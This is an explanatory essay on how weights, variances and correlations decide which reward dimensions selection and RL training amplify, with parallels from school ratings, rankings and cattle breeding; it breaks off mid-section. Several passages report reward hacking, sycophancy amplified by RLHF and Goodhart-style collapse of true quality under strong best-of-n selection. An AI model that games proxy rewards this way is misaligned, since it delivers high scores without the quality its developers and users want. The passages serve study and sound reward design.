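# How the variance of each reward decides what a weighted sum of rewards amplifies

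## What does it mean to train a model on a weighted sum of rewards?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, then train it further on examples of good answers. Most current systems also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a number called a reward, and a training step makes the high-reward answers more likely. One number rarely covers everything a developer wants, so a developer who cares about correctness, helpfulness, length and format computes a separate reward for each, multiplies each reward by a weight that expresses how much it should count, and adds up the results. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in a 2025 post on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user): "The set of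 reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior we get". A reward's influence depends on its weight and also on how much the reward varies from one answer to the next.

### The policy, the rewards and the total score

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses "language model" and "policy" interchangeably and defines both as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. A policy draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so four runs on the same prompt will usually give four different answers, and everything below relies on that variety.

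Some rewards come from a fixed rule. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives two examples. For some mathematics problems, the model must put its final answer in a box, where a program can compare it with the known solution. For some programming problems, a compiler runs the submitted code on test cases. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward design, notes that these are also called "verifiable rewards".

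Helpfulness has no such rule, so developers train a second neural network, a reward model, to predict human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers break each ranking into pairs. They then fit the network by modelling the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ as σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the network's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no prediction, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

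Each separate score of this kind is a reward dimension. With K of them, r1 to rK, and chosen weights w1 to wK, the total score of an answer is

S = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, say this weighting is a common way to encode priorities among objectives. The sums range from simple to elaborate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a model trained to reason at length before answering, adds an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. *OmniSapiens* (2026), on a model for interpreting social behaviour, gives the task reward a weight of 0.8, the format reward 0.2, and a penalty for overlong answers 0.75. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) combines thirty-four components, each a score or a penalty between 0 and 1, in sixteen panels whose weights sum to one. A length gate also multiplies seven of the scores, cutting their credit when the output is far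 too long or too short, so the reward is not purely additive.

### Four ways of acting on the total

Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt, computes S for each, and returns the one with the highest total, without any training. Sriraman and Block point out that multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which answer is chosen. So only the ratios between the weights in a sum matter, and weights of 9 and 1 select the same answer as weights of 0.9 and 0.1. They also analyse a known weakness of the method, which is a form of reward hacking. When n is large, best-of-n tends to pick answers that score high on a learned reward but are poor by the standard that the reward stands in for.

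Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same kind of selection to train a model. Developers sample many answers, throw away the bad ones, and train the model on the rest as if they were human-written examples. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, developers keep every answer whose final result is correct, and all the kept answers count equally.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps every sample but gives more weight to those with higher total scores. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, derive the method from a lower bound on the expected reward. According to them, training only on the top samples amounts to replacing the reward with a yes-or-no indicator, which loses information. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) gives a variant for a different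 class of generative model, in which each sample's weight is proportional to exp(τ·r), where τ sets how sharply the weight rises with the reward r.

Policy-gradient training works in small steps. The current model, or a very recent copy of it, writes a batch of answers. A training step then raises the probability of the better ones and lowers that of the worse ones, and the next batch comes from the changed model. The usual objective is

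expected S − β·KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a frozen earlier version, and β sets the price of moving. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the reason for the penalty: it should help the model keep the abilities it gained in earlier training. Not everyone retains it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues list recent recipes, among them those for the models Magistral and OLMo 3, that do without.

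How strongly a step reinforces an answer depends on that answer's advantage, a centred version of its reward. Centring is harmless on average. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues go through the standard proof that subtracting a baseline, if it does not depend on the answer, leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, and a good baseline makes the update less noisy. Older methods train a separate network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes it from the samples themselves. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers (64 in the original experiments), and answer i receives the advantage

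A_i = (S_i − mean(S)) / std(S)

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Recent versions such as the one in *ReMaRL* (2026) add a small positive constant to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when all the totals are equal.

### Four answers and a constant reward

Suppose a designer cares a lot about format and gives it a weight of 0.90, leaving 0.05 each for correctness and brevity. The model writes four answers to one prompt, all properly formatted.

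| | Format (weight 0.90) | Correctness (weight 0.05) | Brevity (weight 0.05) | Total score S | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.00 |
| Answer B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.995 | +1.63 |
| Answer C | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.935 | −0.82 |
| Answer D | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.935 | −0.82 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.955 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0245 | 1 |

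The variance of a reward is the average squared distance from its mean. For the brevity reward, the four distances are −0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so their squares add up to 0.36 and the variance is 0.09. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.3, which is in the reward's own units. A reward's spread is its standard deviation across answers to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues define reward variance in the same way, for one policy and one prompt, and show that it equals half the expected squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn answers. It therefore measures how far a reward separates the answers that the model tends to write. Razin and colleagues also warn against confusing it with the more familiar "variance" of reinforcement learning, which is noise in the estimated gradient. Reward variance depends on units, since multiplying a reward by c multiplies its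 variance by c².

To compute the covariance of two rewards, we multiply each answer's deviation from the mean on one reward by its deviation on the other, then average the products. The covariance of correctness and brevity is −0.05, which is negative because the correct answers are less brief on average. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and here is −0.33. The format reward is the same for every answer, so its covariance with any other reward is zero and its correlation is undefined.

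The format reward has 90% of the weight but does not affect which of these answers wins, because it adds exactly 0.90 to each total. Best-of-4 picks answer B. If the designer deleted the format reward, the totals would drop to 0.055, 0.095, 0.035 and 0.035, and B would still win by the same margin of 0.04. The GRPO advantages would also stay the same, because subtracting the mean removes anything that all four answers share. Raising the format weight to 0.99 and cutting the other two to 0.005 each would still leave B on top. The advantages would not change either, because the gaps between the totals and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold.

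A constant reward does affect reward-weighted fine-tuning if each answer is weighted in direct proportion to its total. In the table, adding the format reward lowers B's share of the training weight from 43% to 26%. The order of the answers stays the same, but their weights are closer together. Mukherjee and colleagues discuss the same problem with rewards between 9 and 10, where the gradient is scaled by 10 when an equivalent reward between 0 and 1 would scale it by 1, and the estimate becomes noisier. They therefore also study a version that standardizes the rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Exponential weights avoid the problem because adding a constant to the reward multiplies every sample's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

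The same thing happens in published training set-ups. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026), on training a model to write software tests, gives a response that breaks the required format a flat −1, minus a length penalty. The format component is constant among well-formed responses, so their rewards differ only through the other components, such as the number of tests and their correctness. In *Mental-R1*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a format reward of plus or minus α to an answer reward of plus or minus 1, which they multiply by a coefficient η that is larger for rarer diagnoses and smaller datasets. They observe that η matters only while both rewards vary within a group. Once the model has learned the format, η cancels in the normalization and no longer gives rarer diagnoses and smaller datasets more weight.

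If every reward is constant across the answers to a prompt, training on that prompt stops. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the GRPO update as driven by the spread of rewards within a group, so a group in which most answers get the same score contributes little to the gradient, regardless of how many of those answers were wrong.

### Nominal and effective weight

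The coefficient w that a designer writes down is the nominal weight. The effective weight of a reward dimension is the share of the total score's variance that it contributes across the sampled answers:

effective weight of r = w·Cov(r, S) / Var(S)

The distinction comes from educational testing. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) applies it to exams that combine multiple-choice and free-response questions. Effective weights sum to one because the weighted covariances of the parts with the total add up to the total's variance. A part's effective weight can be negative if its correlation with the other parts is negative enough.

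In the table, format has a nominal weight of 0.90 but an effective weight of zero. Correctness has a covariance of 0.01 with the total, so its effective weight is 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.0006, or 83%. Brevity has the remaining 17%. Correctness and brevity have the same nominal weight and both range from 0 to 1, but correctness contributes five times as much.

These percentages depend on the four answers as well as on the reward. If we add a fifth answer that is wrong, has a brevity of 0.6 and breaks the format, its total is 0.03, far below the rest, and the effective weight of format rises from zero to 97%. A different model may produce such answers often or never. Razin and colleagues prove a related result, that the same reward model can separate the outputs of one language model well and those of another hardly at all.

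The designer fixes the nominal weights in advance, but the effective weights depend on what the model writes. A stronger claim, popular as a slogan, is that the most variable reward dimension is amplified most, whatever its weight. The question is whether that is true and, where it isn't, what determines which dimension is amplified by selection and training.

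## Why does the dimension that varies most get amplified most?

A single round of selection is simple enough to work out exactly. It amplifies a reward dimension to the extent that it raises that dimension's average.

### The Price equation

Let ω(y) be the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of answer y. Probabilities add up to one both before and after, so the average of ω over the original answers is one. The new average of a reward r is the old average of ω·r, which gives

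change in mean r = E[ω·r] − E[r] = E[ω·r] − E[ω]·E[r] = Cov(ω, r)

where E is the average over the original answers. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. In biology, ω is an individual's relative fitness and r is any trait, such as tail length. *The Price equation program* (2018) states the condition for this short form, which is that individuals keep their trait values from one generation to the next.

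We can check this with the four answers in the earlier table. Best-of-4 picked answer B, so ω is 4 for B and 0 for the others. The covariance of ω with brevity is 0.3, which equals the rise in brevity from the group's average of 0.6 to B's 0.9.

Covariance normally measures linear association, but it also captures how selection changes a trait's mean, even when selection is as nonlinear as picking a maximum. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains why. The total effect of selection on the mean is the sum of the frequency changes, each multiplied by the trait value, and the covariance equals that sum. Many different patterns of frequency change give the same total, which makes the equation general, but it covers only the mean. If selection favours medium-length answers, it can narrow the range of lengths a great deal while the average stays the same and the covariance is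 zero.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the equation for language models, in the full version that has a second term:

change in mean r = Cov(ω, r) + E[ω·Δr]

Δr is the change in the score that the same answer receives. The covariance is called the selection term, and the rest is called the transmission term. The transmission term is zero for a property of the text such as length, because an answer has the same length whichever version of the model wrote it.

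Two experiments tested the equation on real training runs. In the first, a small open model (Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct) learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included an answer suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions. When they were right 25% of the time (chance level with four options) or 10% of the time, they ended up having almost no influence. At the end of training, the sum of the estimated covariances was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. The second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a different model over 20 GRPO steps, and the estimated and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98.

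This agreement doesn't test the equation, because the researchers calculated ω from the model's probabilities before and after each step, which makes the equation true by definition. The experiments do show that a few hundred or thousand samples are enough to estimate it. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. Predicting a change requires knowing how ω depends on the total score.

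### Weight times variance

Exponential weighting, in which ω is proportional to exp(τ·S), is the easiest case. It also describes an idealised form of reinforcement learning, because the policy that exactly maximises expected S − β·KL is the reference model reweighted this way, with τ = 1/β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from this fact in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and note that practical algorithms approximate this policy when the model is flexible enough and training runs close to convergence.

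Under exponential weighting, the mean of r is E[r·exp(τS)] / E[exp(τS)]. Differentiating with respect to τ gives

rate of change of mean r_i = Cov(r_i, S)

where the covariance is over the answers as already reweighted. At the start of selection these are the model's ordinary samples, so a weak dose of selection raises the mean of r_i by about τ·Cov(r_i, S). Shapira and colleagues prove this for any measurable behaviour, whether or not the reward mentions it. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) has the same kind of identity for the case where selection acts on a substitute for the true reward: the gain in true reward is its covariance with the sample weights.

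Since S is a weighted sum, Cov(r_i, S) is the sum of w_j·Cov(r_i, r_j) over all the rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, every term disappears except the reward's covariance with itself, which is its variance:

Cov(r_i, S) = w_i·sd_i²

So the gain in a reward is proportional to its weight and to the square of its spread. The spread is squared because it has two effects. A reward that varies more moves the total score more, so it is more likely to determine which answers are selected. The selected answers also lie further from the average on that reward, because its values are more spread out.

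For a yes-or-no property that a fraction p of the answers have, the variance is p·(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues show that the shift in p equals this variance times the difference in average selection weight between answers with and without the property. For the same difference in weight, a property found in half of the answers therefore shifts about 25 times as much as one found in 1%. If none of the model's answers have the property, the variance is zero and selection can't amplify it.

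A designer who cares mostly about helpfulness might give it a nominal weight of 0.8 and give length a weight of 0.2. A reward model scores helpfulness, and its scores for different answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. The length reward gives one point per hundred words. The model's answer lengths have a standard deviation of 300 words, so the length reward has a standard deviation of 3. We assume for now that the two rewards are uncorrelated.

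The covariance with the total is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for length. In raw points, length goes up nine times as fast as helpfulness, although it has a quarter of the weight.

That figure of nine depends on the units, though. Suppose the designer gave one point per three hundred words and raised the weight to 0.6 to compensate. Every total score and selected answer would stay the same, but length would now gain only three times as many points as helpfulness. To compare rewards measured in different units, we need to divide each reward's gain by its standard deviation. The result is proportional to w·sd, which is 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for length under either choice of units, so by this measure length rises one and a half times as fast.

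### Best-of-n with normally distributed rewards

An old result in statistics shows that best-of-n gives almost the same answer. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) uses the result to speed up database search and credits it to David and Galambos. If n pairs of values are drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution, the result describes the second value in the pair with the highest first value. Here the first value is the total score S, and the second is one of the rewards in it.

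With normal distributions, each reward splits into two parts:

r_i = mean + (Cov(r_i, S) / Var(S))·(S − mean of S) + remainder

The remainder is independent of S, so picking the answer with the highest S leaves its average at zero. The winner's total is on average M_n standard deviations above the mean, where M_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. Substituting this for S gives

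gain in r_i = M_n·Cov(r_i, S) / sd(S)

M_n grows very slowly with n. A table of expected order statistics from the University of Washington gives M_4 as 1.03, M_16 as 1.77 and M_32 as 2.07. Pham gives the limiting form as √(2·log n), but at n = 16 this is 2.35, a third too high. M_n multiplies every reward's gain equally, so taking more samples increases all the gains without changing their ratios.

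In the example, Var(S) is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so sd(S) is 0.72.

| | Helpfulness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spread | 0.5 | 3 |
| Weight × spread | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Effective weight | 31% | 69% |
| Best-of-16 gain, in units of its own spread | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| Best-of-16 gain, in points | 0.49 | 4.41 |

Best-of-16 picks an answer that is about 440 words longer than average and about one standard deviation more helpful. Exponential weighting with τ = 2.45 would produce exactly the same two gains.

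The other methods from the previous section follow the same pattern. A GRPO advantage is the centred total divided by sd(S), so its covariance with r_i is Cov(r_i, S)/sd(S), which is the best-of-n formula without M_n. For rejection sampling, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) considers a model that imitates only its actions that succeeded on a proxy measure. The model's true advantage changes by the covariance between the true and proxy advantages, divided by the proxy success rate. The change is therefore bigger when the success rate is low, because selection is stricter.

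If all the nominal weights are equal and the rewards are uncorrelated, the most variable dimension does gain the most, both in points and in units of its own standard deviation. But the slogan is wrong to add "whatever its weight". With weights of 0.98 and 0.02 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, w·sd would be 0.49 for helpfulness and 0.06 for length. Best-of-16 would then raise helpfulness by 1.75 of its standard deviations and length by 0.21, even though length still varies six times as much. A designer can use the same arithmetic in reverse to choose weights for a desired result. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* gives a more careful version of the slogan, warning that a term with a small weight and a large variance can dominate the gradient, while OCRia-1's content term, which barely varies, rarely decides the ranking.

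### When the rewards are correlated

Helpfulness and length are unlikely to be independent in practice. If their correlation is ρ, the gain in helpfulness is proportional to

0.4 + 0.6·ρ

where 0.4 and 0.6 are the two values of w·sd. The second part is what helpfulness gains or loses because of selection on length. The sum is negative when ρ is below −0.4/0.6, or about −0.67. Below that point, selecting for a total that is nominally 80% helpfulness makes the answers less helpful. The table shows the gains from best-of-16, again in units of each reward's own spread.

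| Correlation | Effective weight of helpfulness | Helpfulness gain | Length gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 37% | +1.42 | +1.62 |
| 0 | 31% | +0.98 | +1.47 |
| −0.3 | 23% | +0.63 | +1.38 |
| −0.67 | 0% | 0 | +1.32 |
| −0.8 | −24% | −0.38 | +1.34 |

A correlation as strong as −0.67 between two rewards may be rare, but weaker negative correlations also reduce helpfulness's gain. At −0.3, helpfulness gains a third less than it would with no correlation, while length gains only 6% less. When both rewards have positive weights, only the one with the smaller w·sd can fall. Length has the larger w·sd, so it would fall only if the correlation were below −1.5, which is impossible.

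The same rule applies to properties that have no weight in the sum, but these change only through their correlation with the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking and demonstrate it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on each answer's hidden quality and ignored an extra trait that the researchers gave to some answers. GRPO made the trait more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when correlated with low quality.

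### Noise is selected but not reproduced

So far each reward has been a fixed property of the answer, such as its word count. A judge's score may not be fixed, because the same judge may score the same answer differently a second time. Suppose this chance variation accounts for half of the variance in the helpfulness score. Best-of-16 still picks an answer whose recorded helpfulness is 0.49 points above average. If the judge scores that answer again, the expected gain is only about 0.24 points, because half of the recorded gain was luck.

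In the full Price equation, the selection term is +0.49 and the transmission term is about −0.24. The transmission term is negative because the selected answers tend to have lucky scores, and the luck doesn't repeat. Animal breeders have the same problem. A cow may give a lot of milk because of good feed, which her calves don't inherit, so breeders multiply how far the chosen parents exceed the average by the trait's heritability, the share of its variance that parents pass on.

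If the reward that varies most is pure noise, it has the most influence over selection but produces no lasting change, and it weakens selection on every other dimension. Suppose the example also includes a noise reward with a w·sd of 1, larger than either of the others. Its effective weight is 66%, and its recorded score rises by 1.43 standard deviations, more than that of any other dimension, but this gain disappears when the outputs are scored again. The noise also raises sd(S) from 0.72 to 1.23, which cuts the gain in helpfulness from 0.98 to 0.57 and the gain in length from 1.47 to 0.86. GRPO has the same weakness because it also divides by sd(S). Exponential weighting with a fixed τ avoids it with unlimited samples, because independent noise cancels out of the average, but with limited samples the noise makes the result less reliable.

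Differences in reward can also be real but too small to be worth acting on. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a new training method with GDPO, which divides each reward by its own spread before adding them up. In some groups of four answers, the format reward was constant and the length rewards all lay between 0.61 and 0.76. Differences that small would have had little effect in an unscaled sum, but GDPO stretches them to the same spread as any other reward. The paper suggests that part of the gradient may therefore come from noise. This is one of three explanations it offers for GDPO's lower score, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

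### Heavy tails

As n increases, the Gaussian formula makes every gain grow in the same proportion. With other distributions, the gains can grow at different rates even when the variances are identical. In the example, suppose the weights and the other reward's spread are unchanged, but 99% of the answers have the same length and the other 1% are 3,000 words longer. The length reward is then 30 points higher for one answer in a hundred, so its standard deviation is 2.98, almost the same as before. The effective weights are still 31% and 69%.

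In 85% of groups of 16, no very long answer appears, so length is constant and helpfulness alone decides the winner. In the remaining 15%, a very long answer wins however helpful the others are. Overall, helpfulness gains about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.98 in the Gaussian case. In groups of 100, most contain a very long answer, and the gain in helpfulness drops to about 1.1, whereas in the Gaussian case it rises to 1.4. A reward that differs moderately among all the answers can have the same variance as one that differs enormously for a few.

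Shapira and colleagues find a similar reversal under exponential weighting. As τ grows, a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the rest, so a behaviour that weak selection suppresses may increase under strong selection. The paper's exact expression for best-of-n shows why extremes matter so much. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·U^(n−1), where U is the fraction of answers that score no higher than that answer. With n = 16, the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely and an answer at the 99th percentile becomes nearly 14 times more likely.

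*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the limit of very strong selection. It treats a measured reward as the sum of the true value and an independent error, and keeps only answers whose total exceeds a threshold. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has sufficiently lighter tails, the average true value of the selected answers returns to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises, because an extreme total almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error is light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without bound. The proofs require only a sum of two independent quantities, so they also apply to two independent reward dimensions when one has much heavier tails than the other.

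*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases in between, when the true reward has an upper limit. With Gaussian error, the true reward of the answer chosen by best-of-n keeps rising towards that limit as n grows. With Laplace error, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off below the limit, and with heavier tails it eventually falls back to the average for a random answer. In simulations with the heaviest-tailed errors, the true reward peaked and then declined before n reached 512, at all six levels of correlation between score and true reward. A stronger correlation moved the decline and made it smaller but did not prevent it.

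Even Gaussian error can do harm if its variance depends on the quality of the answer. Gui and colleagues prove that when the error varies most among poor answers, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random, because the highest scores come from the answers whose scores vary most. This is perhaps the purest form of the effect that the slogan describes, since a difference in variance alone determines which answers win.

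How often this happens with real reward models is less clear. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. Gui and colleagues tested many combinations of tasks, language models and reward models and found few failures in the tail, all of them in code generation. But in *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured large declines in accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

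These findings are compatible, because the public answer collections that Gui and colleagues used have 32 answers per prompt, too few to show a decline that begins later. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested. Light tails don't guarantee safety either. The favourable result of Kwa and colleagues requires the error to be independent of the true value, and they doubt that it is in practice. Yu and colleagues describe one way independence can fail. When n is large, some answers are unlike those in the reward model's training data, and some of these get high scores for superficial features.

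## Where was this known before language models?

People who designed weighted sums of scores to rank schools, universities, countries and cattle found that a score's influence on the total depends on its variance as well as its weight. Researchers in educational testing learned to measure the mismatch between a score's nominal weight, which the designer assigns, and its effective weight, which is its actual influence on the total. Critics of international rankings concluded that weights don't express importance, and breeders worked out how to calculate the weights instead of choosing them.

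### School and teacher ratings

Testing researchers still use a definition of effective weight that Wang and Stanley set out in a 1970 review. As Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, present it, component i contributes this much to the variance of the total:

w_i²·Var(r_i) + the sum of w_i·w_j·Cov(r_i, r_j) over the other components j

Reward r_i's share of the variance of the weighted sum S = Σ_j w_j·r_j is w_i·Cov(r_i, S)/Var(S). The numerator equals w_i²·Var(r_i) + Σ_{j≠i} w_i·w_j·Cov(r_i, r_j). The first term is the variance that the reward adds by itself. The second is half of what its covariances with the other rewards add to Var(S), because each covariance appears there twice and one copy is counted toward each reward in the pair.

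*The Weighting Game*, a blog post by Matthew Di Carlo that the National Education Policy Center republished, gives an extreme case. A school district bases half of each teacher's rating on "value-added", an estimate of the teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and half on classroom observation. If every teacher gets the same observation score, value-added has a nominal weight of 50% but an effective weight of 100%.

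Di Carlo's real example is Florida, which graded its 67 school districts by adding eight percentages. Reading proficiency and the share of students "making gains" in reading counted equally, but proficiency ranged from 47 to 82 across districts, and gains only from 52 to 68. The best district on gains was 8 points above average, while the best on proficiency was 15 points above. Di Carlo notes that a full calculation would also need the correlation between the two measures, and that some of the variation is error.

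Shear and Nath did the full calculation for Colorado, using the state's 2022–23 ratings of 1,651 elementary and middle schools and 420 high schools. Colorado gives the largest weight to growth, which measures pupils' progress, because average achievement depends on much that happens outside school.

| | Nominal weight | Variance | Effective weight | Effective weight if standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
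| Elementary and middle: achievement | 40% | 501.6 | 47.4% | 37.0% |
| Elementary and middle: growth | 60% | 261.0 | 52.6% | 63.0% |
| High school: achievement | 30% | 475.4 | 38.8% | 30.3% |
| High school: growth | 40% | 167.5 | 28.7% | 40.7% |
| High school: readiness for college and work | 30% | 368.1 | 32.5% | 29.0% |

In high schools, growth has the largest nominal weight but the smallest effective weight. In elementary and middle schools, it keeps the larger effective weight, although achievement varies almost twice as much. In both groups, the components rank by effective weight in the same order as by nominal weight times standard deviation, so the most variable component doesn't always have the largest effective weight.

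The mismatch nearly disappears when every component is first rescaled to the same variance, as the last column shows. This suggests that unequal variances are its main cause. The readiness score also supports this explanation, because its five parts have similar variances and effective weights close to their nominal ones. Shear and Nath see two drawbacks to standardizing. It produces negative scores, which are hard to explain to the public, and it makes a school's score depend on how all the other schools did that year, so years are harder to compare.

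Effective weights need not match the nominal weights exactly. Even with equal variances and no correlation, they are proportional to the squares of the nominal weights, so nominal weights of 40 and 60 would become effective weights of 31 and 69. A mismatch also doesn't make a rating wrong because, as Shear and Nath point out, there is no "true" school rating to compare it with. The danger is that people take the nominal weights to show how much each component influences the rating.

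### The variance that two components share

The Wang–Stanley formula splits shared variance equally by convention. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) uses a generalization of Pythagoras's theorem to show that a component's unique contribution to the total's variance is unambiguously defined if and only if the components are uncorrelated.

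In the Colorado figures for elementary and middle schools, achievement and growth have a correlation of 0.52. Achievement contributes 30% of the variance of the total, growth contributes 36%, and their covariance contributes the remaining 34%. Achievement's share could be anything from 30% to 64%, depending on how the covariance is divided between the two, and the effective weight of 47.4% is the midpoint.

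For selection, though, the equal split has a concrete meaning, because it makes each dimension's effective weight equal to its share of the rise in the total score. In the earlier example with helpfulness and length, best-of-16 raised helpfulness by 0.49 points and length by 4.41. Multiplied by their weights of 0.8 and 0.2, these gains add 0.39 and 0.88 to the total score, or 31% and 69% of its rise, which are exactly the effective weights. This holds for any correlation when the rewards are normally distributed.

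### University and country rankings

A composite indicator combines several statistics about, say, a country or university into one index. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, argue that the weights in such an index are exchange rates between the variables. If publications have twice the weight of teaching, a university that loses one point on publications needs two more on teaching to compensate. The exchange rate doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, but a variable's influence on the ranking does. Designers nevertheless choose weights as if they measured importance, for example by asking experts to divide 100 tokens among the variables.

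The paper's example is a dean who rates staff by the plain average of three scores, for publications, teaching and administration. If the scores are uncorrelated and publications have a variance of 7 against 1 for each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the ratings. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the other two, but its own formula gives 11%.) Standardizing the scores gives them equal influence if they are uncorrelated. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, those two will dominate the standardized average. Each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with it, compared with 0.23 for publications.

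As a general measure of importance, Paruolo and colleagues propose the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

importance of r_i = Var(E[S | r_i]) / Var(S)

To estimate it for teaching, the dean would find the average rating at each level of the teaching score, then divide the variance of those averages by the variance of all the ratings. The result is the fraction by which the variance of the ratings shrinks, on average, among people with the same teaching score. If the relationship is a straight line, this ratio is the squared correlation. Unlike a correlation, this ratio also detects a U-shaped relationship.

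Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio to effective weights because effective weights assume straight-line relationships and can be negative, which makes no sense for a portion of variance. A drawback of the correlation ratio is that its values don't add up to one when the variables are correlated.

One of the rankings they re-examined was the 2008 world university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, a short version of the same work, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo rescale the correlation ratios to add up to 100%. By this measure, a survey of recruiters had an importance of 24%, although its nominal weight was 10%. The ratio of faculty to students, which was meant to capture teaching, had a weight of 20% but an importance of 9%.

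The recruiter figure needs some care. A component with a tenth of the weight adds little variance by itself, so most of that 24% must reflect its correlation with the other indicators. If all six indicators had the same spread, the published correlations would give the recruiter survey an effective weight of about 10%, the same as its nominal weight. (The spreads were probably not identical, because the ranking standardized each indicator and then divided it by the best score.)

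Both measures matter for selection. Best-of-n raises a normally distributed reward by M_n times its correlation with the total, measured in that reward's standard deviations. The squared correlation therefore shows how strongly a dimension will move, whatever the cause, while the effective weight shows how much that dimension contributes to the total's rise. A designer worried about side effects needs the correlation. A negative effective weight is not a defect for selection, because it identifies a dimension that will fall despite its positive weight, as helpfulness did in the earlier table.

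Strong positive correlations between indicators can make their weights almost irrelevant, or "little more than cosmetic", as Paruolo and colleagues put it. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and GDP per capita 33%, but their correlation ratios were 0.81 and 0.84. The correlations among the four indicators were between 0.70 and 0.81, so each indicator ranked the countries in much the same way.

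They also tried to calculate the weights that would produce the importance designers had declared. Assuming linear relationships, exactly one set of weights does this, and for four of the five indexes they tested, it included negative weights. For those four, no set of positive weights could have produced the declared importance, at least by their measure.

One of their suggestions is to stop adding scores. In a method that goes back to Condorcet, the designer compares two countries at a time, and each indicator's whole weight goes to the country with the better score. Spread then has no effect, and the weights do measure importance. However, a tiny lead counts as much as an enormous one.

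### The breeder's index

A dairy farmer wants cows that give a lot of milk, stay healthy and don't eat too much. Each trait has an economic value v, the money that one more unit is worth. The farmer would like to select on

H = v1·g1 + v2·g2 + ...

where g is an animal's breeding value for a trait, the inherited part that it can pass on. But breeding values are invisible. The farmer can only measure the traits themselves, and those also reflect feed, weather and luck.

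The Smith–Hazel index, named after papers from 1936 and 1943, is the weighted sum of measurements that best predicts H. Its weights are the coefficients of a multiple regression:

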